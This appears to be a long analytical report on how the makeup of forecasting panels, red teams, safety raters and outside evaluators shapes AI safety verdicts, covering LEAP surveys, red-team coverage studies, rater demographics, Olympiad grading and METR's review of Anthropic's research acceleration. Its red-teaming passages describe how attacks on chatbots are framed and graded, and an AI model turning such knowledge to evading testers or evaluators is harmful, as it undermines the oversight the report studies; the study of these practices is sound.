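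In the experiment, well-known experts tended to stick to their initial judgments, which gave them extra influence after everyone had a chance to revise. Because the reviewers were anonymous, this doesn't show that people defer to famous names. The effect could be larger in a face-to-face meeting, where members can also see who is famous. It also makes a panel harder to balance. If organisers add a member with a missing point of view and that member gives way whenever others disagree, the panel's verdict may barely change. Teplitskiy and colleagues make the same point about committees in general.

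Misha Teplitskiy told Times Higher Education (*Reviewers change their mind after hearing from 'peers'*) that taking other experts' opinions into account is generally good, but that the worry is that some groups do so more than others. It is hard to say how well the result carries over to AI panels. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) reviewed the randomised experiments on peer review and noted that little such research exists, even on science funding.

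### Whom AI forecasters defer to

People can also defer before they join a panel. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that people who discuss when advanced AI will arrive treat each other's dates as independent evidence, when "all our knowledge about timelines stems from the same (e.g.) ten people". If so, someone who hears the same date from 20 acquaintances will be far too confident in it.

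Clarke ran a survey in October 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two online forums where people often discuss AI risk. It asked whom people deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines, and 91 users answered. The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had written a long report on the subject. Each came up at least twice as often as any of the rest. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky.

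Even this short list has fewer separate sources than names. When Clarke and a colleague grouped people whose views rested on similar assumptions, they put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together. A reader of the results also suspected that some of the people named less often were deferring to the top few.

The survey is only suggestive, because anyone on the forums could answer it and it had no question about how much weight respondents gave each name. Some may have named themselves because their community admires independent views. People can also find it hard to tell whether they are deferring or thinking for themselves. As one commenter on Clarke's post pointed out, someone who hears that AI is a certain number of years away "because XYZ technical reasons" may believe that the reasons convinced them when they just trusted the speaker. Another commenter described the opposite habit of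 automatically rejecting the views of certain critics, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. If a whole community does that, its members' errors will be correlated too.

A little deference to one source can make a panel much less informative. Suppose 40 forecasters each average their own impression with Cotra's estimate, and that the impressions and the estimate are equally reliable, with independent errors. Half the variance of each forecaster's error then comes from Cotra's estimate, so *r* is 0.5 and the panel is about as informative as two equally accurate forecasters with independent errors.

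Many of the experts in the persuasion tournament had attended effective altruism meetups, so forum users overlap with expert panels, though they aren't one themselves. The participants barely changed each other's views, so the views they arrived with probably mattered more than any deference during the tournament.

LEAP provides more direct evidence of a shared source. Its panelists answer separately, but the most common reason they gave for a high forecast on the Millennium Prize Problems was a public claim by Hassabis. OpenAI's agents solved one of the problems, Navier-Stokes, in September 2026 (as reported by Quanta Magazine), so panelists who had raised their forecasts because of the claim did well. If Hassabis had been wrong, they would all have been wrong too, and keeping their answers secret from each other would not have prevented this.

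### Asking panelists to predict the panel

Some questions ask panelists to forecast what other panelists will say, which builds in deference. LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Panelists then estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23 percent for rapid progress and 28 percent for slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported these figures as the probabilities that experts gave to the scenarios themselves.

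In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning. Bouchard also pointed out that panelists had to pick the best match out of three scenarios, so someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described would still have to choose that scenario.

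Another critic, who writes as titotal, worked through the arithmetic. If *p* is the chance of rapid progress, the expected share of panelists who will choose "rapid" is

expected share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

where *a* is the share who would choose it if progress really had been rapid, and *b* is the share who would choose it otherwise. Suppose a panelist thinks that *p* is 23 percent, *a* is 90 percent and *b* is 20 percent. The expected share is then 36 percent, well above the panelist's own probability. The same formula shows how little the reported figure reveals. With those values of *a* and *b*, a panelist who answered 23 percent would think that rapid progress had only about a 4 percent chance.

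A panelist's answer equals their probability only if they expect everyone in 2030 to agree and be right, and even then only under some scoring rules. Bouchard gave the example of asking what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. The true share will be close to 0 or 100 percent, so someone who thinks an eruption is 51 percent likely might answer 100, which is the best answer if the score depends on the size of the error. According to titotal, LEAP scored this question by the square of the error, which makes 51 the best answer. The institute's original reading therefore had some justification, but it required panelists to work this out in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster later admitted misreading the question.

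By 2 December 2025, less than a month after publication, the institute had corrected the report. It now says the average expert expects 23 percent of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. This weakens the contrast between the panel and the leaders of AI companies, because the leaders were predicting what AI would do, while the panelists were predicting how the panel would vote. The rest of the report is largely unaffected, as titotal accepted, because most of its questions are about measurable outcomes.

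Bouchard also thought that the slow scenario could act as an anchor, because it already includes a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. One of the report's authors replied that some panelists instead thought the slow scenario had already happened. Without a second version of the question, nobody can tell how much the choice of scenarios influenced the answers.

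The institute asked about votes because it wanted to reward accurate forecasts, and no neutral judge will rule in 2030 on whether progress was "rapid", just as none could have settled whether OpenAI had reached AGI. A panel vote at least gives the institute an answer to score forecasts against. Ezra Karger also argued that the format separates a panelist's own view from the group's. Even if a panelist would call any outcome rapid, it is still useful to know what that panelist expects the others to say.

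But titotal doubted that one number could separate uncertainty about AI progress from uncertainty about the panel's judgment. A panelist who answers 50 percent may think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will judge it correctly, or that the panelists will answer more or less at random. The format also rewards people for predicting the majority, so a panelist with a well-founded minority view has to set it aside.

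The result of such a vote also depends on who is still on the panel. Suppose 60 of 100 panelists would call the progress rapid and 40 would not. If half of the 40 lose interest and leave before 2030, this composition effect raises the share who call it rapid from 60 to 75 percent, with no change in AI or in anyone's opinion.

In spring 2026, LEAP similarly asked panelists when most of them would agree that AGI exists. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will take five years to admit it should answer 2045. The experts' median date of 2050 therefore reflects both when they expect AGI and how long they expect the panel to take to agree that it exists.

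Panelists could instead give their own probability for each scenario, which nobody would score, and then predict the vote, which the institute could score in 2030. titotal proposed this and also suggested asking how the panel would vote if progress really were rapid. The answers would show how much of each forecast was about AI and how much was about other experts. The extra questions would make the survey longer, and the original question already took up three and a half pages.

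## Who sits on red teams and grading panels

Unlike members of a forecasting panel, who all answer the same questions, red-teamers partly choose their own by deciding what to try on an AI system. Graders then decide which results count as harmful or correct. Membership can therefore affect both a safety test's coverage (the range of harms tested for) and its labelling.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 distinct faults. A red team finds the 60 that its members know to look for, and the graders agree that 70 percent of those are harmful. The developer would hear about 42 faults. Stricter graders could raise that number to 60 at most, because they can't label a fault that nobody has found.

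### What red-teamers look for

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which argues for red-teaming by the public, says the main aim is a full view of a system's "harm surface". Most red teams probably fall well short of this. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that they tend to cover a narrow range of risks, such as harms that are easy to measure or have caused public controversy.

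In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) compared the conversations of three red teams with real conversations that users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. One red team worked for Anthropic, one took part in a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON, and one was their own team at Google. The researchers took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and sorted them into 20 topics, five of which appear below.

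| Topic | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| Passwords and account security | under 1% | 12% | under 1% | 3% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | under 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | under 1% | under 1% | 0% | 13% |

The red teams concentrated on different topics, and none spent much time on the ones users complained about most. That isn't necessarily a failure, since red teams should look for serious harms that ordinary users seldom run into. Membership also can't explain all the differences between the teams, because each member of the STAR team was assigned a rule to make the chatbot break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target.

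Weidinger and colleagues also tested membership more directly. Members of the targeted group carried out half of the attacks on that group, and outsiders the other half. The success rates of members and outsiders did not differ significantly. But the organisers had told both which group to target, so the test can't show whether the outsiders would have thought to target that group themselves.

Whoever writes the instructions may have as much influence on coverage as the team members. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. The instructions ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to a single named risk with its own list of subcategories. They then ran 22,500 simulated attacks with AI models as the red team, and found that changing only the instructions changed how often the attacks succeeded.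 This is good evidence about automated red teams, though people may follow instructions less literally.

In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, one red-teamer described a team whose preset list of keywords limited the harms it could assess. Adding people with different backgrounds would have done little to widen the team's coverage unless they could also add to the list.

### How OpenAI chooses outside red-teamers

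OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that the company's own staff generally set the first priorities, because they have seen early test results and know what new abilities to expect. OpenAI then looks for people with expertise in those areas. For GPT-4, released in 2023, it prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to act autonomously and seek power. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading images and bias.

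Ahmad and colleagues write that the ideal mix of people may also depend on education, gender, age, location and languages. Outside experts can suggest further areas to test, and they sometimes find things the staff did not expect. For example, GPT-4's red-teamers discovered that the model could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which led OpenAI to study the ability further.

The choice of red-teamers can affect safety tests long after they have left. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts modelled on the red-teamers' own, and used them in automated tests. This is much cheaper than hiring people again, but it can copy the team's blind spots. If nobody on the team tried prompts in Tamil, thousands of variations on their prompts probably won't include any either.

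Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI concede that a model may change after the red team has tested it, and that as models become more capable, fewer people know enough to judge how dangerous an answer is. They also acknowledge that red-teamers often have research or business interests that benefit from early access to a model. They treat this as unfair to people who don't get access, but it is also a conflict of interest for those who do. They list fewer "real or perceived conflicts of interest" among the benefits of bringing in outsiders, which can still be true because an outsider with a research interest may have less at stake than an employee.

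Outsiders have had less say over labelling. After a red-teaming campaign, OpenAI decides which findings break its policies and whether to change those policies. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red-teamers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. The biology experts who helped assess ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025 had a bigger role because they also scored the answers.

### Raters' backgrounds and safety labels

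In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They dropped 19 raters for careless work, which left 104. Each rater answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a "yes" to any of them counted as a rating of unsafe.

Google's in-house safety experts had labelled the same conversations. Their label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34 percent of cases. In 30 percent the experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe, and in 4 percent the reverse happened. Switching from the crowd to the experts would therefore have raised the share of conversations labelled unsafe by 26 percentage points, with no change in the chatbot. The experts weren't necessarily right, because they also write the guidelines that define what is unsafe.

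*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the same data. A user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user got back. Thirty-six percent of the 25 White raters called this unsafe, compared with 70 percent of the 23 Black raters. The researchers chose the example to illustrate a disagreement, so it is not typical. Averaged over all conversations, ratings did not clearly differ by race or by gender alone.

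The STAR study found a smaller gap. It had 225 red-teamers and 286 annotators, with many people doing both jobs, and covered 8,360 conversations. Annotators from the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50 percent of cases, and outsiders said so in 41 percent. For stereotypes the figures were 44 and 41 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Weidinger and colleagues give the outsiders' combined rate as 30 percent in their text and 39 percent in a table. The higher figure is more plausible, since the outsiders' rate was 41 percent for each rule.

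In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 raters score 1,000 AI-generated images for harm. The raters were divided almost equally among 30 combinations of ethnicity, age and gender. The probability that a Black rater gave an image a higher harm score than a White rater was 0.57, and the probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55. Age made almost no difference. All of these gaps shrank or stayed tiny when raters judged how harmful other people would find the image.

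The differences on particular images are larger than these small averages suggest. Rastogi and colleagues simulated five-rater panels. For each of the Black, Latino and South Asian groups, they found 24 to 28 of the 450 images about bias that a panel from that group would probably call unsafe and a panel of everyone else would call safe. That is about 6 percent of the images. The share would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers had favoured images on which earlier raters disagreed.

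The study also compared these raters with people trained in safety policy, who missed many of the bias problems that the diverse raters saw. In DICES, by contrast, the experts were stricter than the crowd. The scoring may explain part of this reversal, because Rastogi and colleagues used the higher of each rater's two answers (harm to themselves and harm to others), which makes the diverse raters look stricter. Either way, organisers can't assume that experts will be more cautious than other raters.

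### How a multilevel model separates the causes

Suppose one rater calls half of a chatbot's answers unsafe and another calls 30 percent unsafe. The first may belong to a group that sees more harm, may just be a strict person, or may have had worse answers to rate. A multilevel model estimates these effects together:

rating = overall average + group effect + rater effect + item effect + leftover

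For example, on a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating might be 40. A nasty conversation adds 20 points, the rater's group adds 5, the rater's leniency subtracts 10, and unexplained variation adds 3, so the rating is 58.

The model can separate these effects because each person rates many items and many people rate each item. It estimates a rater's strictness by comparing their ratings with other people's ratings of the same items. It estimates an item's effect by comparing its ratings with those the same people gave other items. A group effect is what a group's members share beyond their individual differences. If a group reacts strongly only to certain items, the researchers can add a term for that combination of group and items.

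The 104 raters in DICES produced 36,400 ratings of whole conversations. An analysis that treated every rating as independent could overstate the certainty of its results and mistake a few strict individuals for a strict group.

Homan and colleagues applied such a model to 101,286 ratings by 252 people, including the DICES raters. Differences between individual raters and between conversations explained 59 percent of the variation. Adding demographics and the stage of data collection raised this to 60 percent. Demographics may explain more than that one point, because the rater effects already included some of their influence. Combinations of traits also mattered. They estimated that East Asian women were 53.5 percent less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call one unsafe.

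Cleaning the data can also cause a composition effect. Homan and colleagues looked for unreliable raters, and one sign they used was that a rater disagreed with everyone else unusually often. They checked each flagged rater by hand, but a careless version of this filter would remove people with unusual views along with people who weren't paying attention. In DICES, the quality checks removed 14 of the 61 men and five of the 62 women.

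Newer studies also find that ratings usually depend more on the item than on the rater's background. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts for harm, most of them borderline. Features of the prompts explained 27.3 percent of the variation in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 percent, or 6.9 percent when the model included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more toxic behaviour online saw more harm, while men, liberals and more educated people saw less. The raters judged users' prompts, so the results may not apply to ratings of AI systems' answers. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), which studied labels for sexist tweets, attributes 92 percent of the variation to the tweets.

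A small share of the variation can still shift a panel's result. If all 2.3 percent came from a difference between two equally large groups, the groups' averages would be about 0.3 standard deviations apart, and adding more people from one group wouldn't shrink that gap.

Who sits on a panel may also matter more for some AI systems than for others. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) analyses 82,256 harm ratings with separate terms for prompts and annotators. It finds that annotators agreed more about answers from GPT-4o and Qwen Omni than about answers from GPT-5 and the Claude Sonnet models. Changing the annotators would therefore probably affect the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet more than those of the other two.

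### What a majority vote removes

Developers usually combine several ratings into one label, often by majority vote. In the lynching example, a panel of five drawn at random from raters like the White ones would have a 25 percent chance of labelling the reply unsafe, compared with 84 percent for a panel drawn from raters like the Black ones. Majority voting would widen the gap from 34 percentage points between individuals to 59 between panels.

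A majority vote on a mixed panel can override the smaller group's judgment. Suppose 15 of 100 raters belong to the group that an insult targets. Twelve of them call it harmful, as do 17 of the other 85. The vote is 71 to 29, so the label is "safe". A chatbot that produced 200 such insults would get a perfect score on them, even though four fifths of the people they target would call each one harmful.

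Weidinger and colleagues tried to avoid this by matching annotators to the group under attack and asking them to explain their ratings. If two annotators differed by at least two steps on a four-point scale, a third person read both explanations and added their own rating. The researchers kept all three ratings. This process takes longer than a vote, and the third person's background can still affect their rating, so the researchers matched that person to the group too.

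### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

Mathematics has a much clearer grading standard than insults do, but people still argue about who should do the grading. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems solved | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Score | 35 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
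| Graders | Three former medalists | The Olympiad's official coordinators |
| Who chose the graders | OpenAI | The Olympiad |

Willison quoted OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the three medalists graded each proof independently and that OpenAI finalised the scores after they agreed unanimously. According to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, OpenAI organised the panel and the grading was reportedly blind. A commentator in *OpenAI’s gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* noted that there was no indication of how the company had paid the graders. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that DeepMind's coordinators used the same criteria as for the students.

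The choice of graders mattered because 35 points was the minimum for gold, according to Scientific American. If official coordinators had an independent 5 percent chance of taking a point off each of OpenAI's five complete proofs, OpenAI would have missed the gold medal 23 percent of the time with the same proofs.

TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reported an objection from Thang Luong of Google DeepMind, who said nobody could verify OpenAI's medal because the company had not followed the official marking guidelines. Luong had a stake because he led DeepMind's own entry, but that doesn't affect whether his objection is valid. OpenAI's best defence was that it had put the proofs online, where any mathematician could check them for mistakes.

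The Olympiad organisers confirmed that DeepMind's answers were complete and correct, but their review did not cover the system or the process that produced them. By the 2026 Olympiad, some companies were reporting perfect scores, again with different graders. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Xiaohongshu had sent its answers to the organisers for grading, while a partner at an American investment firm had tested four other models himself and announced full marks for all four.

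If someone writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, so it no longer matters who employs the graders or how carefully they read. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result is important. DeepMind's 2024 entry used formal languages, after experts had translated the problems. Its 2025 system wrote ordinary prose, which was more convenient but required people to grade the proofs.

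Even counting correct proofs can be hard without a formal check. Howlett (2026) put the best model's score at "six or seven" out of ten research-level problems in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

### When expert graders disagree

Most professional work has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evaluation company Forum AI grades AI systems' answers about the news. Senior experts help write the standards, other experts use them to label answers, and the company then builds an AI judge to reproduce the labels.

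The company measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if graders always agree and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. Its experts scored 0.72 on whether answers were politically neutral. If half of the answers were neutral, random graders would disagree half the time, and an alpha of 0.72 would mean that the experts disagreed on 14 percent of answers. The experts agreed much more than the raters in Rastogi and colleagues' study, who scored 0.24, although those raters had harder cases and no detailed standards to follow.

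When Forum AI's experts keep disagreeing about a standard, the company often takes the standard to be ambiguous and rewrites it. But Goldfarb and colleagues accept that some disagreements are "reasonable pluralism", in which informed people see an issue differently. In those cases, the company asks a larger group of experts and, if they can't agree either, takes a majority vote. The AI judge learns from the winning label. If two thirds of the experts on a panel share an outlook, the judge may apply that outlook to every later answer, without any sign that a third objected.

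### Mistakes, values and a single safety score

A disagreement between groups can come from a mistake, a difference in values, or both. A rater who has never heard of lynching may call the chatbot's reply safe because they missed the reference. If they change their answer once someone explains it, their first answer was a mistake. If they understand the reference and still think a thoughtless reply does no real harm, the disagreement is about values, and more information won't settle it.

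The explanations in the STAR study suggest that both happen. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, which outsiders may not notice or may not mind. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when a chatbot did not challenge a user's hateful remark, which looks like a different view of what a chatbot should do. Some annotators also read the instructions differently, for example on whether a fictional story could break the rules, and clearer instructions would fix that.

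Groups may also share a judgment but use the scale differently. If one group gives a 5 to anything offensive and another reserves it for threats of violence, their averages will differ even if they rank every answer in the same order. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra and Rastogi, 2025) develops ways to measure how closely a group's scores follow the severity of a violation.

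A single safety score hides the differences between groups of raters, and it depends on how much of the panel each group makes up. Suppose one group objects to 10 percent of model A's answers and 14 percent of model B's, while another objects to 30 percent of A's and 18 percent of B's. If the second group makes up a fifth of the panel, A looks slightly safer, with objections to 14 percent of its answers against 14.8 percent for B. If it makes up half, B looks safer, with 16 percent against 20 percent for A. Both rankings are correct for their panels, and the order changes when the second group's share passes a quarter.

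One alternative is to give separate scores for each country or region. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), annotators judge whether an answer encourages harm within the local legal and social context. This suits questions on which laws and customs differ, but it divides the raters into small groups. The paper's Singapore pool had nine Malay speakers and six Tamil speakers, so one unusually strict person could noticeably change a score.

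A single score makes more sense when the disagreement is mainly about facts. People's values don't affect whether a chatbot's instructions for making a toxin would work, and two chemists probably know more about that than 600 members of the public. For insults and stereotypes, it seems better to publish each group's results and its weight in the overall score. The developer still has to decide whether to release the model, but outsiders can then check whether a different panel would have changed the decision.

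## Evaluators who depend on the company they assess

Anyone with an account can test whether a released chatbot produces insults, but very few people can tell whether an unreleased model is speeding up its developer's research, because the evidence is inside the company. The people who judge this are usually the developer's employees, or outsiders whom the developer has given access.

AI that does AI research could help build its successors faster than people can develop safeguards. Anthropic's safety policy therefore calls for stronger precautions once a model could automate this research.

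### Staff surveys as evidence

Anthropic has surveyed its staff about its models since at least May 2025, when the system card for Claude Opus 4 (the document released with the model) included a section called "Internal model use survey". By February 2026 such a survey had become the main evidence about the threshold. The company's models were nearing full marks on most tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer show that a model fell short.

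According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five employees chose something else. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

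One of the five never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected in the original version of its review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no, and expected the company to correct the mistake.

METR had bigger objections to the survey's design. The result would have been the same whether all 16 employees privately put the chance at 40 percent or at 1 percent. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other 11 may have misread the question too, but nobody asked them, so the follow-ups could only lower the number. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

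The survey's wording may also have influenced employees. They read in the opening line that Anthropic would use their answers to rule "ASL-4", a tier of stricter safeguards, in or out. The label on the most important table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might anchor employees towards understating what the model could do.

The sample was also small. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random and had all sincerely said no, up to 17 percent of the staff could have disagreed (at 95 percent confidence).

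Employees have a conflict of interest, since stricter safeguards can delay a product that funds their salaries. But most of the flaws METR found would also have spoiled a survey of outsiders. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The employees were probably right, but their survey was poor evidence for that conclusion.

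One of 18 employees thought the more capable Claude Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the system card. Another summary, *Mythos Preview Saturates Benchmarks, Redefines Capabilities*, reports that four gave it a 50 percent chance of reaching that level within three months.

Anthropic also asked its technical staff how much more productive this model made them, compared with having no AI at all. The average answer was about four times. Yet the company concluded that its overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling progress in this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. A simple formula shows what this implies:

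progress multiplier = (productivity multiplier)^*e*

If doubling progress takes a 40-fold gain in productivity, *e* is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only about 30 percent. If *e* were 0.5, a fourfold gain would double progress. The verdict therefore depends at least as much on *e*, which Anthropic estimated itself, as on what the staff said.

The fourfold figure is hard to interpret anyway. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks whether it means that AI helped as much as if every employee could do four hours of work in each hour, in meetings as well as in coding. The article considers a gain that large very unlikely.

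Anthropic's most direct evidence also came from its staff. Its index of model capabilities was rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where in the data the company placed the change. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they confirmed that they had made those gains without significant help from AI. Those people know best who did the work, but they may prefer to credit themselves over a model. The company admitted that this evidence was the hardest to substantiate in public. It concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. In September 2026, Anthropic still judged Mythos 5.1 to be "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

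An employer can also affect people's answers without giving them a financial stake. In a METR (2026) survey on the benefits of AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast. When asked about the value of their work rather than its speed, METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR suspects that its staff had in mind earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

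### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff need Anthropic's permission to see most of what they assess, though they do not work for the company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the investigation took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it did provide free tokens (the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models), which METR used mostly for data analysis.

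*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. The team worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team, and Brinsa notes that its members were not unanimous. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's capability index, which METR estimated was growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

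Much of the rest of the case is secret. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

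Anthropic's control over what METR publishes has varied from one project to the next.

| METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review of the February risk report | Could redact or veto it | No redactions |
| October review of the August report's section on misalignment | Could redact or veto it | No redactions, minor changes in wording |
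| November assessment of research acceleration | Could redact non-public information | Removed most of the key evidence |
| November summary of tests on Mythos 5.2 | Could review and edit it | METR approved the final text |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR (2026) gives the terms for Mythos 5.2 in a note on independence in its summary. Anthropic made no redactions in the two projects where it could have vetoed the whole review, but many in the one where METR had seen the most. Deeper access gives an evaluator better evidence, but more of that evidence is likely to be too sensitive to publish.

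Two other events during the November assessment bear on METR's independence. Anthropic had agreed to a check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but ended the check before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had also been discussing a job with Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, this person received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. A reviewer would find it much harder to notice a question that the first person had chosen not to ask than to catch a mistake in an analysis.

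### The early-warning threshold

METR examined Anthropic's account rather than simply endorsing it. In August 2026, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga (2026). METR had also read the private version, which Brinsa describes as less sure. The central estimate in that version was a speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

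METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than her colleagues' report, writing that the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

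The estimates behind this disagreement are closer than the wording suggests. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration it found by October, which would mean AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier rate. In informal Slack polls that month, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. With the earlier *e* of 0.19, that speedup would multiply progress by 1.6, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The 1.8 and 1.6 estimates are both imprecise and close to two, so whether a model has passed a threshold of two depends heavily on who decides.

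METR's disagreement is some evidence, though not proof, that its ties to Anthropic did no harm. A team that only wanted to please the company would hardly have questioned its verdict in public. Mowshowitz also says that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so its members seem to have changed their minds after seeing the data. But they might have been blunter if they had nothing to lose. It also isn't clear which verdict Anthropic would have preferred just before it sold shares to the public.

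### The AEF-1 standard and the open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to define independent evaluation in a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluators. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main requirements. Evaluators need at least open-ended access to query the model, and ideally access to its internal workings. They also need enough time and computing power to explore, and control over the scope, the methods and how the results are presented. The standard includes a checklist of possible conflicts of interest for evaluators to fill in.

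On 18 September 2026, AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter calling on every leading AI company to embed independent evaluators. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for organisations that could expect to do the evaluating, such as METR, SecureBio and Transluce. They therefore have a stake in the proposal, but they also know more than most people about what evaluators need.

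The letter has five conditions. METR started work at Anthropic a month before the letter appeared, so the comparison below shows how far existing practice was from the forum's minimum, not whether anyone broke a promise.

| Condition in the letter | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluators control what they write, and no payment depends on their findings | METR controlled its conclusions and took no payment, but used free tokens |
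| Each company uses several evaluators with different expertise | Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture |
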